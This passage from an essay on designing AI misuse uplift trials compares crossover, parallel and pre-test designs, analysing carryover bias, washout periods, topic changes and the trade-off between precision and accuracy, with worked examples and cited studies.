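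In the running example, the carryover and first-session test statistics have an absolute correlation of about 0.89. If AI has no effect and nothing carries over, the carryover test is still significant in 5% of trials, and in about 58% of those the first-session comparison is also significant. The other 95% of trials have the usual 5% false positive rate, so the whole procedure gives a false positive about 7.7% of the time. Raising the carryover test's threshold to 10% to make it more sensitive increases that to about 8.5%.

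The procedure does worse when there is a real gap. With A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, its 95% interval contains the true uplift in only 55% of 50-person trials. With 200 people this falls to 49%, because the crossover estimate converges on the wrong value before the test can reliably detect the gap. Liu and Zhang found the same pattern using numbers from a real survey experiment. Coverage was 92.4% with no gap and fell as low as 43.3% with a gap of 0.19 points on a three-point scale.

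Adding sessions doesn't fix the two-stage procedure. If people alternate between conditions over four sessions, the analyst can test for carryover without differences between people affecting the test. But in the worst case, the procedure's confidence interval can still miss the true effect more than half the time, and adding participants doesn't improve that worst case.

Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, noted that researchers were still using the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. One example is *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, which tested a drug for a rare form of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers found significant carryover on a calculation test, so they used only the first treatment period for that test. They used both periods for the other cognitive tests, where they found no significant carryover.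 The data used for each outcome therefore depended on a statistical test that could easily have missed carryover.

Freeman himself preferred a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve. Its attraction is that the analyst doesn't have to declare carryover present or absent. In a simple version, the researchers state before the trial how far from zero the gap might plausibly be, as an SD around zero. The analysis then corrects the crossover estimate for part of the observed gap, and for more of it if they expected more carryover. This is how the standard error of the uplift depends on that prior judgement for 50 people:

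| Plausible size of the gap (SD) | Standard error of the uplift |
|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0.25 |
| 0.5 points | 0.34 |
| 1 point | 0.44 |
| 2 points | 0.52 |
| Could be anything | 0.57 |

The first row is an ordinary crossover, and the last uses only the first session. A team that thinks a one-point gap is quite possible gets 0.44, hardly better than the 0.45 of a 50-person parallel trial with a good pre-test. The interval is also only as reliable as the team's guess about the gap.

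### How much carryover can a crossover stand?

A slightly biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than a noisy unbiased one. The usual way to compare them is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias:

crossover: 2 × SD² × (1 − rho)/*N* + gap²/4

first session only: 4 × SD²/*N*

Setting the two equal and solving for the gap gives

break-even gap = √(8 × SD² × (1 + rho)/*N*)

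In the running example, the crossover is more accurate as long as the gap is below 1.01 points in either direction, which is the standard error of the carryover test. The test detects a gap of exactly that size about 17% of the time, whatever the sample size. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence of which side of the limit the trial is on. The limit is lower in larger trials, at 0.51 points with 200 people.

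The first session on its own is a weak rival, since any sensible parallel trial would adjust for a pre-test. If the pre-test has *r* = 0.6, the limit falls. It falls further if the parallel trial uses the hours saved by testing each person once to recruit about twice as many people:

| Alternative to the 50-person crossover | Largest gap at which the crossover is more accurate |
|---|---|
| First session only | 1.01 points |
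| Parallel trial, 50 people, pre-test | 0.75 points |
| Parallel trial, 100 people, pre-test | 0.39 points |

If practice helps people equally with and without AI, the learning trials in the last section implied gaps of about 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5 points. Only the largest is above 0.75, but all are close to or above 0.39. So the crossover has an advantage when suitable people are scarce, but that advantage mostly disappears when the limit is paid hours.

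Shi and Ye compared the designs by power instead. They found that a crossover has more power than a parallel trial only if the bias from carryover is smaller than a certain fraction of the true effect. That fraction is 0.41 when rho is 0.3, 0.5 when rho is 0.5 and 0.61 when rho is 0.7. Their formula gives 0.55 for rho = 0.6, so with a one-point uplift, A could exceed B by up to 1.1 points before the crossover lost its advantage.

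That is close to the 1.01 found above, but the limit for power grows with the uplift, while the limit for accuracy stays the same. Power also doesn't measure how wrong the estimate is. When A exceeds B by 1.1 points, both designs find a significant effect about 42% of the time, but the crossover's average estimate is 0.45 points when the true uplift is 1 point. A developer who compares the size of the uplift with a threshold should care about accuracy.

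Shi and Ye's result also covers only carryover that shrinks the estimate. If B is larger than A, a one-sided test gives too many false positives. They consider it plausible that carryover is small relative to the treatment effect in many settings. This assumption is less safe for a knowledge task, where remembered facts can shrink the estimated uplift by as much as half.

### The argument among survey researchers

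Political scientists have debated the same trade-off using much larger samples. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared designs that measure each respondent's opinion more than once with designs that measure it once. They found no significant difference in the estimated effects across six experiments and recommended the repeated designs "whenever possible". Many researchers took the advice, but only one of the six experiments had each respondent answer under both conditions.

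In a far larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) ran six experiments on three samples totalling 13,163 American adults and randomly varied the design. Repeated measurement shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%) and cut the standard errors by a median of 49%. In the three experiments where people answered under both conditions, the shrinkage was 15% and not statistically significant. It was 23% after excluding one experiment in one sample, where the result went strongly the other way.

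*New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* still recommends repeated measures for most survey research, because a typical survey gains more from the precision than it loses to the bias. The published abstract keeps that recommendation for "many practical research applications".

If carryover caused all of a 20% shrinkage, A would exceed B by 0.4 points for a one-point uplift. A 50-person crossover could tolerate that. But the survey experiments changed things like whether a question mentioned "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Respondents had little to learn from the first wording, and may just have wanted to seem consistent. The shrinkage was much stronger among people who accurately reported whether their opinion had changed, although Jordan and colleagues warn that selection could explain this, since the question came after the treatment.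 People who spend a day with an AI system working out how to write a protocol carry over much more, because they keep what they learned.

Liu and Zhang endorse the designs but object to how researchers have followed this advice, with a non-significant carryover test as the justification. They took data from one of the original experiments and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone assigned to one of the orders. The test still found no significant carryover, so an analyst relying on it would have accepted a biased estimate.

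In place of the test, they recommend a sensitivity analysis. It works out how large the gap would have to be to remove the significance of a positive estimate:

gap needed = 2 × (estimate − 1.96 × standard error)

A crossover that estimates one point of uplift with a standard error of 0.25 would stay significant unless B exceeded A by about one point. Researchers then have to argue that a gap of that size is implausible. In the eight papers that Liu and Zhang could analyse, the estimated gap averaged 35% of the effect, and it would have taken 117% to overturn significance. (These gaps are noisy estimates, for the reasons already given.)

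They apply the analysis only to significant results, on the grounds that only those need defending. This is wrong for a misuse trial, where a result of "no significant uplift" most needs defending. Suppose a crossover estimates 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. If A could exceed B by as much as one point, the true uplift could be as high as 1.2. A report on a null result should therefore state how large the uplift could be after allowing for the largest plausible gap between A and B.

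Liu and Zhang also suggest keeping the first-session estimate as a fallback in case the combined estimate proves unreliable. That is reasonable, but choosing between the two after seeing the data brings back a milder form of Grizzle's problem. Specifying one main estimate in the protocol in advance avoids this.

### Does a gap between sessions help?

Drug trials often include a washout period between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body before the second begins. Reader studies in radiology are a closer parallel to uplift trials. Radiologists interpret the same scans with and without software that marks suspicious areas, commonly about four weeks apart so that they forget the cases.

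There is some evidence that medical images are easy to forget. *Does visual expertise improve visual recognition memory?* (Evans, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) found that radiologists and cytologists, who examine cells for disease, recognised images from their own field much less reliably than pictures of everyday objects and scenes. But the experiment tested memory soon after viewing, so it supports the idea of a washout without showing how many weeks one should last.

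A radiologist has to forget the answer to a particular case. An uplift trial can avoid this problem more simply by using a new task in the second session. The harder problem is that participants who used AI first may have learned how to approach such tasks, including the order of the steps, the key terms and which sources are worth reading. Forgetting the original question after four weeks doesn't mean they have lost this knowledge. Students in Contractor and Reyes's trial kept their advantage from AI for at least a week. StatTools' *Cross Over Trials Explained*, a university help page on statistics, warns that the effects of educational treatments may be permanent.

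Partial forgetting still reduces the error. Suppose A is 1.5 points and B is 0.5, and people forget half of what they learned during the gap. A falls to 0.75 and B to 0.25, so the error in the uplift falls from 0.5 points to 0.25. But with a long gap, more people drop out, the developer may update the model, and participants have weeks in which to read about the subject or try a chatbot at home.

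Shi and Ye call changes in what people do behavioural carryover, and think a washout does little to remove it. Their example is an HIV prevention trial with 247 young women and girls. Some used a monthly ring for six months and then switched to daily pills, and the others did the reverse. Someone used to a ring that needs no daily effort might find the pills a burden. The trial had no washout because withholding protection would have been unethical.

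The ring's advantage in adherence was 7.6 percentage points in the first period and 8.4 in the second. Shi and Ye conclude that carryover is unlikely to have changed the result much, which seems too strong. With 247 people and adherence near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two periods' advantages is at least 9 percentage points, as long as rho isn't negative. The data are consistent with a difference of 17 points or so in either direction, about twice the size of the effect.

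Jordan and colleagues randomly varied how much of the survey separated the two measurements. Greater separation didn't reduce the shrinkage and may have slightly increased it. The gaps lasted only minutes, so this is weak evidence about whether waiting weeks would reduce the shrinkage.

### Changing the topic

A more promising approach is to give the second session a different subject, so that facts learned in the first don't help in the second. The best-known example in AI research is Kestin, Miller and colleagues' (2025) *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a trial with 194 students on a Harvard physics course. The students had one lesson on surface tension and, a week later, one on fluid flow. In the first week, half worked with an AI tutor at home while the other half had an interactive class, and in the second week they swapped. Students took a test before and after each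 lesson, and the typical gain with the AI tutor was more than twice the gain from the class.

Everyone studied the same topic in the same week, so neither the difficulty of the topic nor the passage of time could favour the AI. Each week was a small parallel trial, and the crossover estimate is the average of the two weekly estimates. Uplift researchers could copy this with two groups instead of four by having everyone do topic 1 in the first session and topic 2 in the second, and randomising the order of AI and no AI.

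Learning about surface tension from the tutor would have directly helped a student answer few questions about fluid flow. But both topics use the idea of pressure, so a better grasp of pressure could have carried over. Study habits could also have carried over, as could a student's opinion of the class after a week with the tutor.

Unlike an uplift trial, this trial measured what students had learned, so learning within a lesson was the effect of interest. In an uplift trial, people have the AI while they do the task, and what they learn from it causes the bias. The trial also compared the AI with a class, rather than with internet access alone.

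The two remedies deal with different kinds of carryover. These are judgements about mechanisms, since no uplift trial has compared them:

| What people carry over | After a gap of several weeks | With a new topic |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the first task | Partly forgotten | Mostly useless |
| Notes and drafts | Still there unless researchers collect them | Mostly useless |
| General methods and search skills | Mostly remain | Remain |
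| A better idea of what to ask the AI | Mostly remains | Remains |
| A habit of using the chatbot | May fade | Remains |
| Disappointment at losing the AI | Probably fades | Remains |
| Fatigue | Gone | Remains |

Researchers can combine the remedies by changing the topic and leaving a day or two for people to recover. In the example with A = 1.5 and B = 0.5, remembered facts make up one point of A. A new topic that removed all of them would leave A and B both at 0.5, so there would be no bias. If 0.4 of that point were really general method, which carries over to a new topic, the estimate would be 0.2 points too low, an acceptable error in a small crossover.

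New topics also reduce precision, because someone who is good at one may be less good at the other. If rho falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the minimum detectable effect of the 50-person crossover rises from 0.71 to 0.87 points, still well below the 1.27 points of a parallel trial with a good pre-test. The largest gap at which the crossover is more accurate than that trial falls from 0.75 to 0.66 points. Topics that share no facts but need the same skills may be hard to find, particularly in a specialised field where much of the skill is knowing the facts.

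### An unaided first task for everyone

A design can avoid the crossover's carryover gap if nobody works unaided after using the AI. Everyone does the first task without AI. The researchers then randomise people to do a second task with or without it, and compare the arms on the second score, adjusting for the first by analysis of covariance.

Everyone starts the second task after one unaided session. Practice, fatigue and familiarity with the graders' expectations are the same on average in both arms because everyone acquired them before assignment. No one carries facts from the AI into an unaided session, so A drops out. The first score is a safe covariate because it is also measured before assignment. Anyone who quits after the first task leaves before randomisation and can't unbalance the arms. Liu and Zhang classed 14 of the 33 survey studies they reviewed as having a fixed first stage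 like this, and note that the carryover gap doesn't affect those 14.

Sharing the same learning doesn't guarantee that it helps both arms equally. The AI arm averages 6 + B and the other arm 5 + P, where P is again what an unaided first session adds to a later unaided score, so

estimate = true uplift + (B − P)

The estimate is right if practice helps as much with AI as without it, but B is probably smaller than P. In the last section's example, where P was 1.0, A was 0.6 and B was 0.3, this design would give an uplift of 0.3 points, which is further from the true uplift of one point than the crossover's 0.85.

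The 0.3 still correctly estimates how much AI helps people who have already attempted one such task alone. That may be the relevant effect for a determined attacker who has been working on a problem for a while, but not for a complete beginner. Setting the first task on a neighbouring topic reduces the difference because it teaches less that is directly useful in the second, but its score will also predict the second score less well.

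The larger drawback is that matching a 50-person crossover takes 160 participants when *r* = 0.6. Half of them also never use the AI during the trial, which may put off recruits who joined to try it, though researchers can offer access afterwards.

Using a full first task as a pre-test also takes many hours. It gives a more precise estimate than spending the same hours on about 100 people who take a short quiz with *r* = 0.6 only if its own *r* is above about 0.82. It makes more sense when people are scarcer than hours, because a trial of 50 people with a first task at *r* = 0.8 could detect an effect of 0.95 points.

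As a compromise, Ho and Min propose randomising again before the second session, so that some people have AI twice, some once and some never. Each session is then a valid randomised comparison, and combining the two gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.99 points with 50 people, rho = 0.6 and adjustment for the first score. But people who used AI in the first session may gain less from it in the second because they remember what they learned. If A were 1.5 points because of remembered facts, and those people could learn nothing new from the AI, the combined estimate would be about 0.7 points for a true uplift of 1, compared with 0.5 for the crossover. Ho and Min regard this design's assumptions as more credible than those of an ordinary crossover, but they don't recommend it for estimating average effects either.
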